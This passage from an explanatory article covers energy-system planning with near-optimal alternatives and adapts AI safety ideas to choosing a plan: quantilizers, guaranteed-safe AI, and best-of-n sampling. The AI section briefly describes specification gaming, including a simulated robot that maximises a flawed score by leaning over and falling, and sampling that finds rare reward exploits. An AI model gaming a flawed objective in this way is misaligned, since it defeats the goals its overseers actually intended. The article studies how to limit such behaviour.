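minimize a × (repetition of earlier plans) + b × (unwanted capacity) − c × (wanted capacity),

where a, b and c set the balance between variety and preferences. Each favourite guided a search for 45 new plans. A sixth search, also for 45, combined the features of all five favourites except those that contradicted one another. This gave 270 plans in total.

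No real people took part in the test. Lombardi and Pfenninger assumed five preferences, which they considered plausible after interviews in Portugal:

- low energy imports
- wind farms that are not concentrated in a few regions
- little new infrastructure overall
- little reliance on large, centrally planned projects
- little use of hydrogen.

For each preference, they took the 10% of plans that best satisfied it and picked one at random as a favourite. They could then check the new plans against known preferences, which would be impossible with real people whose reasons were unclear.

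The second search produced a larger share of plans that matched four of the five preferences. To estimate how many plans could serve as compromises, Lombardi and Pfenninger added up each plan's scores on all five, with equal weights, and counted the plans within 25% of the best total. The count rose from roughly 3 plans in the original set (about 1%) to roughly 49 in the new one (18%). They also compared the compromise plan from each set that spread wind farms most evenly. Both plans had about 20 gigawatts of onshore wind, but the one from the original set put most of it in two regions, while the one from the new set spread it much more widely.

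The exception was the preference for little new infrastructure, because pushing wanted technologies to high levels adds equipment. Lowering the threshold in step 3 from 15% to 10% raised the share of plans with little new infrastructure, but the share was still slightly smaller than in the original set. The lower threshold also left fewer plans that avoided large central projects.

Step 3 assumes that people like a plan because of its unusual features. The plan that represented low hydrogen use also had many solar farms and a larger grid, so the program searched for plans with more of both. Those features may help a system manage without hydrogen, or they may have been there by chance, since the plan was drawn at random. Taking only the most popular plans could also leave out a minority with strong objections. Lombardi and Pfenninger caution that having more compromise plans makes agreement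 easier but doesn't guarantee it.

### Planning a university's energy supply

Real decision-makers took part in a project at Ruhr University Bochum. *Modelling to generate alternatives for decarbonizing the energy supply* (Esser, 2024) describes a model of the campus's electricity, heating and cooling in 2045, with no carbon dioxide emissions. According to Finke and colleagues, the researchers and the university defined the problem together and exchanged data to build and check the model. After seeing the cheapest plan, they agreed on how much extra cost to allow and which variables to change. In a final workshop, they turned their experience into a procedure for other organisations.

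In the model, a wide choice of technologies was available at only 1% above the lowest cost, and the researchers narrowed the options to five plans. Some of these differed in how many technologies they used, which matters because a more varied supply takes more work to build and maintain. Others might be useful for research and teaching. The university intended to use the results to guide internal discussions of preferences and to commission feasibility studies.

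Bergup and colleagues point out that the interests of the people involved did not guide the search for these plans. So they began their own study of the same campus by asking 16 people what they wanted from an energy supply. The group included managers, students, staff, energy experts and a climate initiative. Their answers led to 11 measures, from running costs to the number of truck deliveries.

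For most of these measures, Bergup and colleagues identified the technologies that contributed most and least to the measure, then searched for plans with more or less of each group. This produced a wider range of results than changing one technology at a time for investment cost, staffing, technical difficulty and use of campus space.

Twelve of the participants then explained how they would trade one objective against another. Two answered together, so there were 11 sets of preferences. Most participants rejected simple addition of scores, because it lets a very good result on one objective make up for a very bad result on another. Bergup and colleagues instead used

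V = (w₁v₁^γ + … + wₙvₙ^γ)^(1/γ),

where each v is a plan's score on one measure, from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. Setting γ to 1 gives an ordinary weighted average, while lower values penalize weak results more. They chose 0.2.

Suppose a plan scores 1 on one measure and 0.1 on another, with equal weights. Its total is 0.55 if γ is 1, but only 0.36 if γ is 0.2. A plan that scores 0.5 on both measures totals 0.5 either way, so it ranks second when γ is 1 and first when γ is 0.2. The Portuguese test used simple addition (γ = 1), so some of its 49 compromise plans might do too badly on one preference for people to accept.

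The cheapest campus plan ranked between 50th and 200th out of 691, depending on the participant. It was in the top tenth for only three of the 11 participants, and no plan was in the top tenth for all of them. Although the cheapest plan was nobody's favourite, every participant ranked it above most of the alternatives, so offering the alternatives helps only if people can find the ones they prefer.

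Participants disagreed most about heat pumps and about boilers that burn biomethane or wood pellets. People with similar rankings often came from different parts of the university, so a single representative from each institution might not capture the range of views. The rankings left out technical reliability because the model did not represent it, although several participants considered it important.

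### How much extra would people pay?

Bergup and colleagues conclude that people seem willing to accept extra costs in return for other benefits, but the rankings support this only indirectly. Running costs and investment costs were separate measures, and 10 of the 11 participants gave running costs the most weight among the economic objectives. A plan could therefore rank above the cheapest one partly because it had higher investment costs and lower running costs, even if it offered no other benefit.

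The participants also did not have to pay for their choices. Lau and colleagues warn that people's stated preferences can differ from those their choices reveal, and that both can change with new information. The range offered might also influence the answer, since 10% looks modest on a scale that goes up to 125%, the limit in the Arctic project.

Bergup and colleagues allowed plans to cost up to 30% more than the cheapest one, citing Trutnevyte's British study as evidence that people generally accept this much. But part of the extra cost in that study was unplanned. Lombardi and colleagues call for more research on willingness to pay in different settings. Such studies would be more informative if researchers asked people about an actual bill and a specific benefit, such as paying 50 euros a year to keep turbines off a particular hill.

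### Five levels of use

Lombardi and colleagues recommend five levels at which a planning study can take near-optimal plans into account, inspired by a 1969 ladder of citizen participation:

1. **Acknowledge the limits.** State that a cost-optimal result may overlook good alternatives.
2. **Test important claims.** Before calling a technology indispensable or unnecessary, minimize or maximize it within a budget.
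3. **Show the flexibility.** Explore different technologies, locations and timing, and repeat the analysis with tighter and wider slacks.
4. **Map the whole space.** Do this for a few key variables, and explain how an extreme choice for one technology limits the others.
5. **Design plans with the people affected.** Use their input to extend the search, then look for a plan they can agree on.

The second level may need only one or two extra model runs, so there is little reason to skip it. The fifth requires modelers and people who can run a fair discussion. Lombardi and colleagues say it still needs larger and more varied field trials.

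### Can anyone find a convenient plan?

A company or ministry could search the near-optimal plans for one that suits it, then present that plan as almost as good as the cheapest. This would be easy in Bochum, where all but one of the technologies could reach their full potential in at least one plan within 30% of the lowest cost. Nearly every supplier could therefore find a plan that made the most of its product. The human-in-the-loop method might be open to similar abuse because it counts people's choices without requiring reasons. An organized group could steer the second search towards its own technology.

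Even when a report gives only the cheapest plan, a modeller with a stake in the result can influence which plan that is. Near a flat optimum, they can adjust one cost assumption slightly and call their preferred plan optimal. A report that presents the plan as near-optimal at least states how much more it costs than the cheapest one.

Lombardi and colleagues recommend stating the slack openly and testing other values. It would also help to fix the slack before the search begins and to ask whoever proposes a plan what benefit justifies its extra cost. The modeller can then look for the cheapest plan that provides the same benefit. If a company defends a plan that costs 8% more than the cheapest one because it saves farmland, and another plan saves just as much farmland for 2% more, saving farmland cannot justify the other 6%.

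This check works only for benefits that a model can measure. People have to judge for themselves any claims about the look of a landscape or trust in a developer, unless they agree to choose a plan by lot.

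## What would it cost to pick a near-optimal plan at random?

Picking a near-optimal plan at random would use up most of the allowed extra cost. If an analyst tracks eight variables and picks at random, with equal probability, from all the plans within 1% of the lowest cost, the chosen plan will cost on average about 0.8% to 0.9% more than the cheapest one. In Neumann and Brown's fully renewable European power system, that is about 2 billion euros a year. These figures come from algebra and simple assumptions about how cost rises away from the optimum, not from runs of a planning model.

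The idea of picking a near-optimal plan at random comes from AI safety research. A random draw from a wide set of good plans is less likely than a search for the cheapest plan to select one that looks cheap only because the model left something out.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to an AI system that always takes the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Applied to planning, a quantilizer works in three steps:

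1. Start from a base distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability. The probability might reflect how likely a person would be to propose that plan.
2. Rank the plans by modelled cost, and keep the cheapest ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen fraction q.
3. Draw one of the plans that remain, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 1, the result is a draw from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, the result approaches the cheapest plan in that distribution.

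Let D(a) be the base probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let h(a) be the harm that plan a would do and that the model leaves out, with h(a) never below zero. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. The planner does not need to know what the harm is or which plans cause it.

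Suppose engineers submitted 1,000 plans, each with the same base probability. One of them would cause 10 billion euros of damage, but the model leaves that damage out, so the plan looks like the cheapest.

| How the planner chooses | Chance of picking the flawed plan | Expected hidden harm (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0.1% | 10 million |
| One of the cheapest 10% at random | 1% | 100 million |
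| The cheapest plan | 100% | 10 billion |

MIRI adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. To keep the limit for every possible kind of harm, a planner can't give any plan more than 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer minimizes average cost within that rule by giving the cheapest plans as much probability as it allows.

A planner can get the same limit by drawing n plans from the base distribution and taking the cheapest. The chance that a given plan is among the n draws is at most n times its base probability, so the expected hidden harm is at most n times the base level. AI developers use this method, called best-of-n, to choose among a language model's answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. With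 the 1,000 plans above, the chance of drawing the flawed one is 1% in ten draws and 63% in 1,000.

### Where the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that hidden effects are harmful or neutral. If some plans have hidden benefits, those benefits can cancel the harm done by other plans in the base distribution, which makes the average look harmless. The quantilizer might then keep the harmful plans and drop the beneficial ones.

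Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out the effect. Let k be the average net harm under the base distribution and c the largest hidden benefit that any plan can have. The guaranteed limit on net harm rises from k/q to

k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

If k is 0.1% of system cost, c is 1% and q is 0.1, the limit rises from 1% to 10%. If hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee.

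Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games in which the software received a flawed measure of success. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score was how far it leaned forward. Software trained to maximize that score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers instead learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human play.

The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true goal in all three games. In the hopping game, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat software that imitated all the human play, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that software. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game. Carey's quantilizers were also approximations, since they learned from a sample of play and copied it imperfectly.

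These tests support the claim that quantilizing can avoid the worst results of maximizing a flawed score. They provide little evidence about planning models, where the flaws are different and records of thousands of human attempts at the same problem rarely exist. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a page on a forum about AI and rationality, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

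### Guaranteed-safe AI

A separate line of research tries to prove that an AI system's actions are acceptable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check.

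In energy planning, the world model could be a detailed simulation of the grid. The specification could require that supply meets demand in every hour, emissions stay under a cap and the cost stays within a budget. Verifying a plan against a linear program is easy, since a computer only has to plug in the plan's numbers and check each constraint. Proving that the plan works in a realistic grid, with uncertain weather and equipment failures, is much harder.

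Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimizing. A cap on cost is one example, because making a plan cheaper once it is within budget doesn't satisfy the cap any better. If many plans pass, someone still has to choose one. A random draw is one way to choose without searching for extremes, although it is not part of their scheme.

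A verifier can rule out the harms in its specification, but only as far as its world model is accurate. If the model has at most a 1% chance of being wrong in any year, a plan that provably works in the model for 25 years has at least a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of working in reality. A quantilizer can't rule out any harm for certain, but it also limits harms that nobody thought to specify.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme on it. The programme's original plan, in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), listed long-term planning of transmission networks as a possible use. The updated plan, in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), still mentions balancing the energy grid, but the first applications focus on cybersecurity.

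### The expected cost of an even draw

Let ε be the slack and n the number of key variables. Suppose first that cost rises in a straight line from a single cheapest plan, at a rate that may differ between directions. The plans that cost at most t above the minimum then form a smaller copy of the near-optimal space, t/ε times as wide in each of the n dimensions. The copy's share of the volume is (t/ε)ⁿ, which is also the chance that an even draw costs at most t extra. The average follows from adding up the chances of exceeding each cost:

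expected extra cost = ∫₀^ε [1 − (t/ε)ⁿ] dt = ε × n/(n + 1).

If cost instead rises with the square of the distance from the optimum, the smaller copy is √(t/ε) times as wide. Its share of the volume is (t/ε)^(n/2), and the expected extra cost is ε × n/(n + 2).

| Key variables | Share of the slack spent, linear case | Share of the slack spent, quadratic case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
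| 5 | 83% | 71% |
| 8 | 89% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% |

The share rises with the number of variables because there are more ways to be far from the optimum than close to it. With eight variables, the chance that a randomly drawn plan uses less than half the slack is 0.4% in the linear case and 6% in the quadratic one.

The region with wind, solar and gas is an exact example of the linear case. At 2% slack, its near-optimal plans fill a triangle whose corners cost 0%, 2% and 2% above the minimum. Because cost is linear, a plan picked uniformly at random from the triangle costs, on average, the mean of the three corners. That is 1.33% above the minimum, or two-thirds of the slack.

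For any linear program, the linear formula gives an upper limit on the average extra cost, n/(n + 1) of the slack ε. Moving a near-optimal plan part of the way back to the optimum reduces its extra cost at least in proportion, so the plans that cost at most t extra fill at least (t/ε)ⁿ of the near-optimal space. The average is lower when cost rises only slightly across a wide region around the optimum.

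Neumann and Brown's results for solar power look more like the quadratic case. Their system could lose a third of its solar capacity at 1% slack and all of it at 10%. If the extra cost rose with the square of the reduction and reached 10% when no solar was left, 1% slack would allow a 32% reduction, compared with 10% if the cost rose linearly. This checks only one technology, and others may behave differently.

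The cheapest version of their system costs 246 billion euros a year, so each percent of slack is about 2.5 billion. With eight variables, the formulas give:

| Slack | Largest extra cost (billion euros a year) | Average, linear case | Average, quadratic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 12.3 | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 24.6 | 21.9 | 19.7 |

Neumann and Brown searched eight totals, but one of them, all wind power, is the sum of onshore and offshore wind, so at most seven can vary independently. With seven variables, the average at 1% slack falls slightly, to 2.2 billion euros in the linear case and 1.9 billion in the quadratic one.

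### When the extra cost is worth paying

Picking a near-optimal plan at random is better on average than choosing the cheapest plan if it reduces hidden costs by more than it raises modelled cost. Suppose the cheapest plan crowds its turbines onto one site, which makes its hidden costs higher than a typical near-optimal plan's by 3% of system cost. At 1% slack, a uniform random draw would, on average, reduce hidden costs by about 3% of system cost and raise modelled cost by at most 0.9%.

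If the model's omissions are equally likely to affect every plan, the draw has no such advantage. The plan with the lowest modelled cost is still the best guess, and drawing a different one would waste about 2 billion euros a year in the European example. Random choice therefore makes sense as protection against flaws that systematically steer an optimizer toward particular plans, but not against ordinary errors in the data.

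Picking a plan at random also makes sense only for flaws in the model that the planner can't identify. If engineers know that a model ignores the cost of crowding, they can add that cost and get the full benefit without choosing at random.

### Giving cheaper plans more weight

Instead of treating all the plans within a budget equally, a planner could make expensive ones less likely. One option is to weight each plan by

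exp(−β × extra cost),

where a higher β favours cheaper plans more strongly. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* describes the same form of rule for language models. In that 2026 paper, it comes from maximizing a reward while keeping the choice close to a base distribution.

If cost rises linearly and the base distribution is even, the amount of space at extra cost t grows in proportion to tⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying this by the weight gives a gamma distribution, whose average is

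expected extra cost = n/β.

With eight variables, β must be 8 per billion euros for the average extra cost to be 1 billion. A plan that costs 1 billion more than the optimum then has about 1/3,000 of the optimum's weight. The average is that high because many more plans cost about 1 billion extra than cost close to the optimum. In the quadratic case, the same β would give an average of half a billion.

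This method doesn't limit how much extra the plan can cost. In the linear example, there is about a 1% chance that the extra cost exceeds 2 billion euros. A planner can cap the extra cost, which also lowers its average.

The weights provide a guarantee similar to the quantilizer's. Let Z be the average weight over the base distribution. Since no weight exceeds 1, the probability of any plan rises by a factor of at most 1/Z, and the expected hidden harm rises by at most the same factor. Again, the guarantee is useful only if the planner knows the base distribution and has reason to think it fairly safe.

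### Why an even draw guarantees so little

Picking uniformly at random from the near-optimal plans keeps the modelled cost within the slack. To also limit harm that the model leaves out, the planner has to treat the draw as a quantilizer and work out what fraction q of some wider base distribution the near-optimal plans make up.

In the region with wind, solar and gas, the wider distribution could be all the ways of supplying exactly 100 TWh, with every mix equally likely. Half of those mixes are within 2% of the minimum cost, so the expected hidden harm of a random near-optimal mix is at most twice that of a mix drawn from the whole set. At 1% slack, only an eighth of the mixes are near-optimal, and the limit rises to eight times. A tighter budget therefore saves money but weakens the guarantee, and the effect grows with the number of variables. Halving the slack multiplied the limit by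 four here, with two variables, and in the linear case would multiply it by 256 with eight variables.

The same effect makes the guarantee very weak in larger models. Suppose a planner considers a range for each of eight technologies, such as 0 to 1,000 gigawatts (GW) of solar power, and near-optimal plans span half of each range. Those plans fit inside a smaller box with (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, of the original volume. Even if they filled the smaller box, 1/q would be 256. They usually fill much less of it:

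| Shape of the near-optimal space | Share of the smaller box it fills | 1/q |
|---|---|---|
| The whole smaller box | 100% | 256 |
| An ellipsoid, as with quadratic costs | at most 1.6% | at least 16,000 |
| A diamond, as when each technology has its own fixed penalty per gigawatt | 0.0025% | about 10 million |

A limit of 256 times the harm of a random plan might still be useful if random plans were nearly harmless. But a random plan from the box may leave demand unmet or build far more than anyone needs, and nobody has a record of the hidden harm such systems cause. The box is also arbitrary, and doubling the length of every range would multiply 1/q by another 256 without changing which plan the draw selects.

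### Starting from plans that people would propose

A better base distribution contains plans that people have built or would seriously consider. Suppose a regulator collects 200 proposals from utilities, engineers and residents' groups, and 20 of them cost at most 1% more than the minimum. If the regulator picks one of those 20 at random, the expected hidden harm is at most ten times the average for all 200. The regulator may also have some idea of how large that average is, because earlier projects have left records of delays, lawsuits and power cuts.

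A smaller q lowers the extra cost but raises the limit on hidden harm. Suppose the proposals' costs are spread evenly from the minimum to 20% above it, and their hidden harm averages 0.1% of system cost. The cheapest fraction q of the proposals then costs on average 10q percent more than the minimum, and the limit on hidden harm is 0.1/q percent of system cost.

| q | Average extra modelled cost | Limit on expected hidden harm | Sum |
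|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |

The sum is lowest when q is 0.1. If hidden harm averaged 0.4% instead, the best q would be 0.2, because a planner should select less strongly when the initial proposals are less trustworthy.

Human proposals also have weaknesses as a base distribution. Past power systems mostly burned fossil fuels, so they offer few examples of zero-emission systems. A quantilizer can never choose a plan that has no probability in the base distribution, however good the plan is. And if all 200 teams used the same planning software, their proposals may share its flaws. The guarantee would still hold, but only relative to a base that already contains those flaws.

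AI systems could cheaply supply thousands of proposals, but the same difficulty would arise. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested all shared one cost model, so their plans are a poor substitute for proposals from people who use different models or none.

### Drawing the technologies together

A planner can't reliably get a near-optimal plan by drawing the amount of each technology separately from its near-optimal range, because the amount of one that is near-optimal depends on the amounts of the others. In the region with wind, solar and gas, only a quarter of the pairs of wind and solar totals drawn this way would be near-optimal at 2% slack. With eight variables and an ellipsoidal near-optimal space, at most 1.6% of draws would be.

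Real technologies depend on one another. Across Neumann and Brown's near-optimal designs, systems with more batteries tended to have more solar power, while those with more hydrogen storage or transmission tended to have more wind. Hydrogen storage also replaced gas turbines. Drawing each technology's total separately could combine a lot of solar power with too little storage to use it, so the planner has to draw a complete set of totals from a map of the near-optimal space.

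But even a joint draw leaves most of the plan to an optimizer. After drawing eight totals, the planner must still decide where to build and how to run the system, normally by minimizing cost again. If the model wrongly assigns no cost to crowding, it will still put the chosen amount of wind power on the windiest sites. The draw protects against hidden harms that depend on the totals, such as relying too heavily on one technology, but not against those that depend on where things are built or how the system is run.

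Drawing the locations at random too would address this, but with 100 variables instead of eight, an even draw would use up about 98% or 99% of the slack. Any limit based on an even spread over a box would also become practically meaningless, since (1/2)¹⁰⁰ is less than one part in a million trillion trillion. People's proposals avoid part of this problem because each already includes a set of locations.

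### A fixed plan in the middle

A planner who wants to avoid extreme designs could pick the centre of the near-optimal space. If the centre is the average of all possible draws, it costs no more than the average draw, because the lowest cost of reaching a set of totals is a convex function. In the region with gas, the centre and the average draw both cost 1.33% extra. If costs rise equally on both sides of the optimum in every direction, the centre is the optimum itself and costs nothing extra, while a uniform random draw still uses most of the slack.

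A fixed centre is also easier to explain and leaves room to change the plan later, although that flexibility added about 7% to the cost of the robust European design by Grochowicz and colleagues.

The centre, however, has no equivalent of the quantilizer's guarantee. Choosing one plan with certainty multiplies its probability by an enormous factor, so if that plan has a hidden flaw, the region is certain to get it. A fixed rule is also easier for interested parties to manipulate. A company can move the centre towards its technology by persuading the analyst to list that technology as three separate variables. This would also shift the average of an even draw, but the company could not be sure of the result.

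The centre is probably the better choice for most planners when they mainly worry about getting an extreme design or about circumstances changing. The case for a random draw is stronger when someone might exploit the selection rule, whether a company with a stake in the result or an AI system that searches for weaknesses.

### Who answers for the draw?

Residents who ask why a power line crosses their valley may not accept the answer that a computer picked the plan at random. Public authorities usually have to give reasons for their decisions, and the fact that another plan would have been just as good is as much a reason to reconsider the chosen plan as to build it.

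An authority can still justify the steps before the draw. It can publish the slack, the constraints and the list of eligible plans, let people challenge them, and commit to a public source of random numbers. Ammann treats similar questions as unsolved in guaranteed-safe AI, including how to make specifications legitimate to the people they affect and how to let people contest them.

Committing in advance matters because redraws are easy to abuse. If 1% of the eligible plans favour a particular company, an official who secretly draws 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one of them. The official could then present that plan as the result of a fair lottery.

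People should still be able to reject a plan with an obvious defect. If reviewers would veto a fifth of the eligible plans and the planner redraws after each veto, each remaining plan becomes 1.25 times as likely to be chosen. With q at 0.1, the limit on hidden harm rises from 10 to 12.5 times the base level. This increase is small enough to justify a human check, which may remove more harm than it adds.

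A lottery can also make everyone worse off. In the Bochum study by Bergup and colleagues, a plan drawn at random from all 691, each equally likely, would have ranked below the cheapest one 71% to 93% of the time, depending on the participant. The set included plans that cost up to 30% more than the cheapest, so a smaller slack might have done better. But if people can say what they want, it makes more sense to draw from the plans most of them like than from every plan within the cost limit.

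### Drawing more than once

Planners revise their plans every few years, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. With q = 0.1, each draw can make a given choice ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so five draws can make a given sequence of choices 100,000 times as likely. If the harms of the choices simply add up, the total is still at most ten times the base level. The factor of 100,000 applies when the harm comes from the combination, for example if five decisions each close a different source of backup power.

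Drawing a whole pathway at once keeps the limit at ten times even for such combinations. The planner would rank complete plans to 2050, keep the cheapest tenth and draw one of those. This costs more on average than taking the cheapest tenth at every step, and the pathway needs rules for responding to new prices and demand. A single draw also avoids switching between plans that need different infrastructure. A region that drew a wind-heavy plan in one year and a solar-heavy plan five years later could build a port for turbine parts and then have no use for it.

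If 30 countries all follow the optimum of the same flawed model, the flaw affects all of them, but if each draws its own plan at random, some will probably avoid it and the others can learn from them. Neighbouring countries would still have to coordinate, because two plans that each rely on imports from the other country can both look affordable and then fail together on a calm winter evening.
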